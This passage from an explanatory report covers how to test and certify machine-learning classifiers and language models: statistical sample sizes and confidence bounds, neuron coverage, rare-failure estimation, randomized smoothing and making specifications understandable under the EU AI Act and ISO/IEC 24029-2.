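But images with equal scores can also differ in validity. KID is computed over a whole set of images, so every photo with the same combination of changes gets the same score. In the CIFAR-10 examples, one photo remained recognisable while another with the same score did not, and some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than others with better ones. A score for text can also fail to reflect a changed label, since adding "not" to a review reverses its sentiment but leaves nearly all the words in place.

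The cut-off also affects the result, because a strict one removes many of the inputs that are hard for the classifier. An auditor should set it before seeing the classifier's accuracy, ideally from human judgements like those behind the human-tolerated ranges. It also helps to have people inspect a random sample of failures and estimate how many are genuine.

### Why neuron coverage lost favour

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed judging a test suite by its neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. On three networks that classify digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, which seemed to leave room for more thorough tests.

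Activating a neuron doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that test suites built for higher coverage detected fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers from leading software engineering venues and found that 21 did not use their methods to improve the accuracy or robustness of any model. Most of these papers proposed new test inputs and judged them only by how much they raised coverage.

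Newer versions of the measure have problems too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading one and found that its score can change when the same tests are put in a different order, and can fall when a test is added. A tester could therefore raise a suite's coverage by deleting some of its tests.

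## Deciding pass or fail from a sample

A classifier that gets 96% of a sample right may still miss a 95% requirement, because another sample could have given 94%. How much a result shows depends on the sample's size, how the tester drew it, and how many other tests they ran.

### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from the conditions the requirement covers and fails the classifier if it makes any error. If the classifier's true accuracy were 95%, it would get $n$ inputs right in a row with probability $0.95^n$. For 59 inputs this is 4.8%, and it is lower for a less accurate classifier. A run of 59 right answers therefore supports "accuracy is at least 95%" at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a 99% requirement needs 299 right answers in a row.

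A tester who allows errors needs more inputs. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of at most $k$ errors in $n$ inputs is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} e^i (1-e)^{n-i}.$$

The value of $e$ at which this sum equals 5% is the upper bound on the error rate, and 1 minus that value is the lower bound on accuracy. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. It gives these sample sizes:

| Errors allowed | Inputs for a 95% requirement | Inputs for a 99% requirement | Chance that a classifier with 98% accuracy passes the 95% test |
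|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 76% |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 | 92% |

The smallest test takes little work, but it rejects most classifiers with 98% accuracy. Its 95% confidence means that a classifier that misses the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the classifiers that pass are good. For example, if an auditor tests 90 classifiers with 94.9% accuracy and 10 with 98%, about four of the first group and three of the second will pass.

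It takes far more inputs to show that a classifier meets the threshold when its accuracy is only slightly above it. A common approximation puts the lower bound at $\hat{a} - 1.645\sqrt{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})/n}$, where $\hat{a}$ is the observed accuracy. If $\hat{a}$ is 96%, this bound reaches 95% at about 1,040 inputs. The exact bound is stricter and reaches 95% at about 1,350. If $\hat{a}$ is 95.5%, even the approximate bound doesn't reach 95% until about 4,650 inputs.

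In the earlier example with 1,000 product reviews, the label stayed the same for 96.4% of reviews with two typos. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 95.3%, so the classifier passes. With three typos, the label stayed the same for 94.2% of reviews, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.6% to 95.6%, so the sample doesn't establish whether the classifier meets the requirement.

Testers have to decide in advance how to handle such cases. *QuantiBias* (2026), a test of whether compressing a language model makes it more biased, fails a model if its rate of endorsing stereotypes rises by at least 3 percentage points and the 95% interval for the rise excludes zero. The same standard applies to a fall in its rate of rebutting stereotypes. If endorsements rise only among the answers in which the model goes along with the request, the result is a "conditional rise". Any other model passes.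 Under this rule, a smaller test makes it easier to avoid failing. If the interval extends 5 points either way, a model with a measured rise of 4 points doesn't fail, because the interval includes zero. If the rule instead requires evidence that the model meets the standard, a smaller test makes it harder to pass, as with ResNet50 in the check by Hu and colleagues.

### Many tests on one model

A model that meets none of 20 requirements has up to a 5% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is up to 64%. The spec sheet would then list a range where the model doesn't meet the requirement. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk of a wrong pass by the number of tests. At 0.25% per test, a 95% requirement with no errors allowed needs 117 inputs instead of 59.

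*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses this correction for rules on when a language model should decline to answer. It splits a total risk of 10% between two error rates. One model made only one error of the first kind in 28 cases (3.6%), but it failed because the upper bound on that error rate was 16%, above the 15% limit.

An auditor who releases a model only if it passes all 20 tests doesn't need the correction for that decision. A model that misses even one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement, so its chance of release is also at most 5%. The greater risk is rejecting a good model. If a model has a 98% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has only a 67% chance of passing all 20.

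Testing in a fixed order can also make the correction unnecessary. The auditor tests at 10 degrees, then 20, then 30, and stops at the first failure. A false entry can appear on the spec sheet only if the model passes the first test whose requirement it doesn't meet, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Repeated attempts are harder to account for. In AuditAI's pipeline, a model that fails goes back to the designer. If the designer changes almost nothing and the auditor draws a new sample each time, a bad model has up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the old sample is worse, because the designer can train the model on the inputs it got wrong. TestifAI stops testing early to save model runs, which also requires a bound that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

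### Changed copies of one image

The binomial bound assumes independent inputs. Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 100 photos at 11 brightness settings, and it gets the same 4 photos wrong at every setting. Treating the 1,100 results, 44 of them errors, as independent gives a lower bound of 94.9%. But the extra copies add no information about other photos, so the sample is 100 photos with 4 errors, and the lower bound is 91.1%.

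The simplest solution is to use each photo once, at a randomly chosen severity. A tester who wants several copies of each photo can calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing photos from the sample, keeping all copies of a photo together. *DERELAB* (2026), a reasoning benchmark for language models, resamples whole conversations in this way 10,000 times.

The tester can also treat a group of related inputs as one observation. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a language model sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Each set counts as one success if a separate program finds no bias across the answers. Altered copies of a single photo are a valid sample only when the claim is about that photo, for example that the classifier gets it right at 95% of brightness levels.

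### Estimating the probability of rare failures

If a classifier fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of finding no failures. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the classifier fails on 1 in a million inputs, it takes about 3 million.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced this cost with multi-level splitting, a technique that physicists developed for rare events. It needs a score for how close each input is to a failure, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The classifier fails when this difference reaches zero. The procedure then works as follows:

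1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and find the level that the top 10% of their scores reach.
2. Discard the other inputs and copy the remaining ones until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
4. Set a new level from the new scores and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share that fails in the last. If six rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 40% fail in the seventh, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.4$, or 4 in 10 million.

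Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 specifications, 172 were known to have counterexamples. Plain random sampling with ten billion samples took about 3 minutes per specification and found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found counterexamples for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. It also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million weights, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

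If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the procedure stops and reports zero. It correctly reported zero for all 328 specifications without counterexamples, but a zero doesn't prove that no counterexamples exist. The random steps could miss a small group of failures with no near-failures around it. Webb and colleagues also warn against relying on the method where an attacker chooses the inputs, because even a failure with practically zero probability is then a danger.

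### Testing whether failures are below a limit

An auditor often needs to know only whether the failure rate is acceptable. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called PROVERO to decide this. The user sets a limit $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and a permitted risk $\delta$. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the failure rate is at most $\theta$, and "no" with at least that probability if the rate is above $\theta + \eta$. There is no guarantee for rates in between.

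With a limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a risk of 1%, estimating the rate directly takes over 55 million samples. That precision is unnecessary if the true rate is 30%. PROVERO therefore starts with tests that can recognise a rate far from the limit, then halves the gap each time until it can decide. In this example it needs 4,246 samples. It divides the permitted risk among all the tests it might run, again using the Bonferroni correction.

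Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to measure how often random pixel changes alter a network's answer for a given image. For one photo and the ImageNet classifier VGG16, it needed about 700,000 samples to test a failure-rate limit of 0.1% with a tolerance of 0.1%. A "yes" then supports a failure rate of at most 0.2%. PROVERO's general-purpose bounds are loose, and an exact binomial test could distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% with about 33,000 samples at the same 1% risk of error. Even so, PROVERO reached a decision in more than 98% of cases on five large ImageNet networks, while ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, timed out on all five. Verifiers have since proved some narrow specifications for VGG16, but not for the largest current models.

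### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, but it treats the vote among them as a new classifier. Noise with a normal distribution gives a guarantee about this vote. If the original classifier gives the winning class on a share of at least $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, the vote can't change for any input closer than

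$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The binomial bound supplies $p$. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.3% with a 0.1% risk of error. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.46 = 0.62$. With 100,000 unanimous copies it rises only to 0.95.

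This works for a network of any size, but the radius covers only small controlled changes. It is the straight-line distance between images, calculated over all pixel values. Brightening a photo with 150,528 values by 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale moves it a distance of 3.9. A radius of 0.62 therefore covers a uniform brightness change of only 0.4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

Adding the noise to the severity gives a more useful range. Suppose each copy is brightened or darkened by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 levels. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, the vote is guaranteed to stay the same for shifts of up to 49 levels either way, provided that no pixel reaches black or white. Wong and Kolter did something similar with the latent codes of their generator. Rotation needs an extra allowance in the calculation, because averaging between pixels keeps two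 small turns from exactly equaling one large turn.

The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the original classifier may still fail at some brightness within the range. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the vote and run the model 1,000 times per photo. Baluta and colleagues also show that the best classifier for smoothing may not be the most robust one by the usual measure. In their illustration, one classifier has its nearest counterexample far away but is wrong on most inputs beyond that point, so the vote is wrong. Another has a counterexample close by but few overall, so the vote is right.

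### Certifying language models over a distribution of prompts

Researchers now apply statistical certification to language models, which are too large for ordinary verifiers and often available only through a company's servers. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) replaced the fixed test set with a program that generates random prompts. The conference version is titled *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026). Their tool, first called QuaCer-C and then LLMCert-C, uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease.

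For general knowledge, the program starts from a fixed entity and picks a random chain of up to five connected entities. It turns the chain into a multiple-choice question, choosing among different names for the same thing. It then adds a passage about each entity, plus an irrelevant passage in the harder version, and shuffles the passages. The specification is this whole procedure, including the probability of each choice. The tool draws 250 prompts and computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a right answer.

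Averaged over 50 starting entities, GPT-4o's interval on general-knowledge questions was 80% to 89% without irrelevant passages and 62% to 74% with them. On medical questions, irrelevant passages lowered the interval from 97–100% to 85–95%. The models tested are now old, but the same method works on newer ones. Each of the 50 general-knowledge intervals has 95% confidence, so two or three could be expected to miss the true value. An auditor who picks out the worst entity therefore needs to correct for multiple tests.

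*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a general programming language. A Lumos program specifies how to assemble a random prompt, how to judge the answer, how many samples to draw and which bound to compute. Each run starts from the same state to keep the samples independent. The judge must not retain earlier answers, and neither it nor any other tool may change during the test.

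Their driving example generates road scenes in a simulator and shows them to models that answer questions about images. On clear roads, they asked "Is a right turn possible?", where the right answer was always "yes". The interval for Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. (The paper gives the sample size as 200, but the reported accuracy of 83.2% in clear weather is impossible with 200 images. It would fit 208 right answers out of 250.)

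The interval describes random scenes from this program, judged by this rule. It doesn't show that 3% to 10% of right turns on real wet roads would go well. The paper calls the model's answers in the rain unsafe, but in one of them the model advised against turning because of poor visibility, which a careful driver might also do. Qwen2-VL was better at deciding whether to stop in the same rain, with an interval of 79% to 90%, than in clear weather, where the interval was 49% to 61%. That test mixes blocked and unblocked roads, so the score of a model that always answered "stop" would equal the share of blocked roads written into the program.

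Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the way they choose answers is part of the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with prompts designed to extract an email address. They first sampled one answer per prompt in the usual way, and got an interval of 94% to 99% for the probability that the model keeps the address private. When they accounted for every possible answer, weighted by its probability, the average bounds were 52% and 76%.

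### When the sampling distribution doesn't match the conditions of use

Every bound in this section applies only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct a bad choice of distribution. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car trained on traffic in Tokyo. The manufacturer claims that it can drive in large European cities because they are similar. More test drives in Tokyo would not settle this claim, however many there were.

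*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far error rates can exceed a chosen limit when the questions change. In its tests, a model answers only when its stated confidence is above a threshold. Thresholds for five models were chosen to keep the error rate to at most 20% on ARC, a set of science questions, then reused on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. With a limit of 10% and a correction for multiple tests, no model got a certified threshold on either set.

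An auditor who doesn't know the conditions of use can draw a separate sample for each part of the range and report a bound for each. If the lower bounds are 98% for faces within 20 degrees and 86% from 20 to 30, a user who expects half of the faces in each group can calculate a lower bound of 92%, and one who expects 90% in the first group gets 96.8%. The two bounds need a correction if both are to hold at once with the stated confidence. The user can change the mix without new tests, but the bounds are valid only if the faces, cameras and backgrounds within each group resemble those in the sample.

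## Making specifications understandable to end users

Suppose a factory installs a camera at its workshop door and uses a classifier to check that everyone is wearing safety glasses. Three people need to understand what the classifier's tests cover, each to make a different decision.

The auditor decides whether to approve the model by checking that the specification matches the real need and that the evidence shows the model meets it. To do this, the auditor needs to know, for example, whether the 95% applies at every head angle or only on average. The factory is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Its managers decide whether their door, lighting and staff match the tested conditions, and what should happen when they don't. A guard at the door sees "no glasses" on a screen and has a few seconds to decide whether to stop the person or ignore the message.

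### One requirement in seven forms

Take the requirement that, at every head angle up to 30 degrees left or right, the classifier gets at least 95% of people right.

| Form | The requirement in this form | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $A(s) \ge 0.95$ for every $s$ in $[-30, 30]$ | The meaning, for anyone who doesn't know the symbols |
| Real-world units | "Right for at least 95% of people at every head angle up to 30 degrees left or right" | What 30 degrees looks like |
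| Named level with photos | "Works for slightly turned heads", with photos at 0 and 30 degrees | The 95% |
| Boolean query | `angle <= 3`, with the result "97% on average" | The unit, and any single level below 95% |
| Text prompt | "a photo of a person in safety glasses, head turned" | Both figures |
| Spec sheet | "Head angle: pass, 0 to 30 degrees" | The threshold, and whether it applies to an average |
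| Model card | "For faces looking towards the camera. Accuracy 97%, lower for turned heads" | The end of the range, and a pass or fail |

Real-world units suit the factory, which can measure head angles in its own photos, but they can still be ambiguous. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proving robustness (ISO/IEC, 2023), gives an example in which face capture performs worse as the view moves "above 30 degrees or below 20 degrees from straight on". This probably means a camera more than 30 degrees above the face or more than 20 degrees below it. A hurried reader could take "below 20 degrees" to mean a nearly straight view, which gives the best performance. The example also gives no accuracy for any angle.

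Photos suit the guard, who can compare them with the face on the screen. The most useful ones come from just inside and just outside the range, say at 28 and 35 degrees. Boolean queries, such as TestifAI's, let the factory ask about its own mix of conditions, like turned heads in dim light. Text prompts can describe conditions that have no unit, such as fogged lenses, but the reader has to guess how much fog the tester meant.

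A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model. The format dates from 2019 and covers the model's intended uses, test data, results and known limits. A card should also give separate results for different groups of people, cameras and surroundings, so it could include a table of accuracy by head angle. But developers choose what to put in it, and many would give a single overall figure. A spec sheet is narrower than a model card and easier to check.

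The three readers need different forms of the specification. The auditor could keep the formula and the test data, the factory could get the sentence in degrees with a table of results, and the guard could get two photos and an instruction. Someone then has to check that the versions agree. If the photo labelled "slightly turned" shows a head turned 40 degrees, the guard will trust the classifier at an angle where nobody has shown that it works.

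It would also make sense to test these documents on the people who will use them. Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked people whether AuditAI's generated X-rays looked real, but didn't test whether users could interpret its spec sheet.

### Can people check a formal specification?

Researchers often call formal specifications interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for requirements about events over time. They found 25 from 2012 to 2022, and no paper had tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the specifications.

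Siu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. In each of 30 cases, participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, whether some of those plans would lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. Participants earned more for correct answers.

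On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to err by approving specifications. They were usually right about valid ones, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An auditor who did the same would miss the gaps that the audit should find.

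Putting the formulas into words didn't clearly help. The experiment presented cases as raw formulas, English text with indented conditions, or decision trees. People preferred the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language. The project began after two of the researchers heard a talk in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. They tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before:

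| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The most common mistake in writing LTL formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a condition applies only to the present moment, but people often leave it implied in English. About half of the 2021 students also thought that "red until green" could be true if green never came on. Leaving out "at every angle" similarly makes a strict robustness requirement vague.

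Both experiments used formulas about sequences of events, which are harder to understand than a single condition on accuracy. Readers may better understand "95% accuracy at every angle up to 30 degrees", but an auditor should check by asking a few of them to explain it in their own words.

Writing requirements in ordinary language has problems of its own. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports that when participants described how objects should be arranged in a box, they often left out conditions and used words inconsistently.

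### Translation by language models

Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into formal specifications. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software projects, five times each, which produced 450 formulas. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

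One of the hardest requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions. GPT-5 mini's formula was, in effect, "if automatic control is on and neither condition applies, the override is permitted". A system could also permit the override when one of the conditions applies and still satisfy this formula. The mistake is easy to miss in English too, because people often read "if" as "only if".

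The models also explained each formula in a paragraph or two for developers who don't know LTL. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations helpful when they judged the formulas, but didn't test the explanations on non-experts.

In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), a language model turns the user's requirement into a formula, and a separate step restates the formula in plain language without access to the original requirement. The user accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong with it, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the requirement was that a blind "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes", but the restatement was that the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds. A user can spot this difference without being able to read the formula.

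The main experiment used 500 requirements, with language models acting as the user. The two strongest translators produced a correct formula on the first try for about 89% of the requirements. With feedback, the simulated user accepted a formula for 99.2%. Experts reviewed 634 formulas that the system had accepted and confirmed 629 of them.

People also tried the method on 40 requirements with each of seven translators. They accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four strongest models. Acceptance doesn't prove that a formula was right, though, and the experts reviewed formulas that the automated judge had accepted, not these. Ye and Yin also tested a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of the time. With one mid-sized translator, the share of accepted formulas rose to 92.0%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. The share of correct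 formulas could fall further if people approve restatements as readily as they approved specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment.

Other recent work leaves the same question open. *ClarifySTL* (2026) asks users to clarify vague requirements before translating them. Its ten participants all had at least three years of experience with the formal language, so the results don't show how well a factory manager would do. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) assumes that non-experts can't judge whether a formula matches their intentions. It instead asks them to sort examples into acceptable and unacceptable, and to give hints in plain language. An auditor could do something similar for a classifier by showing the factory's managers photos at various angles and asking which ones the system has to handle.

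*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) tested explanations on practitioners. Twenty-five people, mostly software developers, read requirements that a program had derived from regulations, first without explanations and then with plain-language ones. Their average clarity rating rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and their confidence in acting on the requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40% to 59%, which is better evidence than the ratings because people can think they understand something when they don't. Part of the gain may have come from reading each requirement a second time.

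### Telling people where the AI is weak

The guard only needs to know when to doubt an answer, not how to interpret a specification. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short messages for this purpose, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They call these messages behaviour descriptions.

The study recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw an AI's answers and was told only that the AI was 90% accurate overall, and one saw the answers along with behaviour descriptions for the AI's weak spots, which were types of input such as very short reviews or two similar woodpeckers. Everyone labelled 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five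 items from one weak spot and 20% of five from another.

People given the descriptions did better than people working alone at spotting fake reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, with 95% confidence) and identifying birds (by 0 to 16 points). There was no significant difference for satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right, which left little room for the AI to help.

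In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the AI's answers with behaviour descriptions and people who saw them without. This is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to add descriptions. The significant differences in overall accuracy were between people with no AI and people with both the AI and the descriptions, so these results only indirectly support the paper's conclusion that descriptions can significantly improve joint decisions.

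The descriptions helped most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers followed its mistakes and so did worse than people working alone, but the descriptions prevented this.

A warning helps only if the reader knows what to do next. On the fake reviews, the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy in either weak spot. There were only two answers, so when the AI was 20% accurate, choosing the opposite one would have been right 80% of the time, but people apparently didn't work this out. "The model is usually wrong here, so choose the other answer" might have worked better than a percentage. For the guard, an instruction such as "head turned too far, ask the person to face the camera" would be better still.

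The descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A survey of users' opinions would therefore have missed the effect on the woodpeckers.

### What a pass doesn't promise

The result "Passed: 95% accuracy within 30 degrees" applies only to faces within that range, so a classifier with 97% accuracy at 30 degrees and 40% at 35 would pass. End users can easily misread it as "this system is 95% reliable". A spec sheet can make the limit clearer by giving results on both sides of it, for instance 96% at 30 degrees, 91% at 35, 78% at 40 and "not tested" beyond that.

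The figure also doesn't apply to each person. If the classifier can't recognise rimless safety glasses, an employee who wears them may set off the alarm every morning, even though the system is right for 95% of staff.

The guard could also mistake the 95% accuracy for the chance that a "no glasses" message is right. That chance depends on how many people forget their glasses. Suppose 2,000 people pass the door, 100 without glasses, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups. It catches 95 of the 100, but it also raises a false alarm for 95 of the other 1,900, so only half of the "no glasses" messages are right. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without glasses, 95% of them would be right. If the spec sheet gives accuracy for each group separately, the factory can do this calculation and tell the guard to expect about half of the messages to be false alarms.

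A list of known weak spots can also make users trust the AI too much elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues believe that their descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for items without a warning. That was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was 95% accurate on those items. In a factory, the absence of a warning may only mean that nobody tested that condition, so the list should also warn users about untested conditions.

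### Recognising an input outside the tested range

In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions appeared automatically whenever an item belonged to a group on which the model performed poorly. A spec sheet doesn't flag such items, so if it gives a limit of 30 degrees, someone or something has to determine the angle of the face at the door.

It helps to write a specification's range in terms of things that people or instruments can observe. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines an attribute as a property that can be distinguished "by human or automated means", and it requires clearly defined attributes for the conditions in which a network operates. Brightness and head angle both qualify, since software can compute brightness from the photo and a separate program can estimate head angle. AuditAI's latent codes are harder to use, because a photo's pose number can lie within the range on the spec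 sheet even though no proof covers that photo.

The check has to allow for measurement error. If the limit is 30 degrees and a program's estimate of the head angle can be off by up to 5, the system should accept only estimates up to 25. Every face it accepts will then be within the limit, but it will also reject some faces between 20 and 30 degrees that would have been fine. The program also needs testing under the same conditions as the classifier, because poor light may cause errors in both.

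The classifier's confidence cannot replace such a check. The traffic-sign network that Afzal and colleagues examined assigned 99.99% confidence to one of its wrong answers.

Some inputs pass every check and still differ from anything in the tests. The angle of a face may be within 30 degrees and the light within its allowed range, but the spec sheet may have no result for turned heads in dim light. The person may also be wearing a visor, which the spec sheet doesn't mention. The factory can look for such cases by checking a random sample of the classifier's answers by hand each week. If accuracy on the sample falls well below the test results, conditions at the door probably no longer match those in the tests, even if the factory can't yet identify the difference.

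### The EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of this information for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The AI Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figures, but calls for the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for use must include the accuracy levels and the metrics used.

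Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions to be clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect either. A table of accuracy by head angle would be a natural way to meet this requirement, but the articles don't prescribe a format or require providers to test the instructions on readers. The instructions are also written for deployers, so the guard depends on what the factory passes on.

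*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. One practical difficulty is that the word "appropriate" lets the provider choose the range and the threshold, at least until standards exist.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from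 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect.

A legal requirement to write clearly may not produce clear documents. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of an AI system for its end users under a policy that required plain, accessible language. None fully complied, and many resembled internal documentation for machine-learning experts, with terms such as "confusion matrix". Stricter enforcement of the policy did not fix this.

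### ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2 does more to make a claim exact than to make it readable. A network's domain, in the standard's terms, is the set of conditions in which it operates. A requirement that the output stay the same when the input changes is a stability property. To check one, the developer must state at least the domain, the possible outputs and the property. The property must hold over the whole domain, not just for a set of examples. Developers may compare two networks' results only if both networks perform the same task and were checked over the same domain with the same objective. These rules would prevent a supplier from presenting a pass within 20 degrees as equal to a competitor's pass within 30.

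The standard also warns that a proof about one test image doesn't extend to other images. A spec sheet that combines many such proofs into a single range should include the same warning.

The list of things to state doesn't include an accuracy threshold, so a model can meet a stability criterion without being accurate. The British standards body BSI lists the 2023 edition as current in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 24029-2* (2023). ISO and IEC wrote the standard for AI developers who have to assess robustness, so the developer or the auditor has to put the result into terms that the factory and the guard can use.
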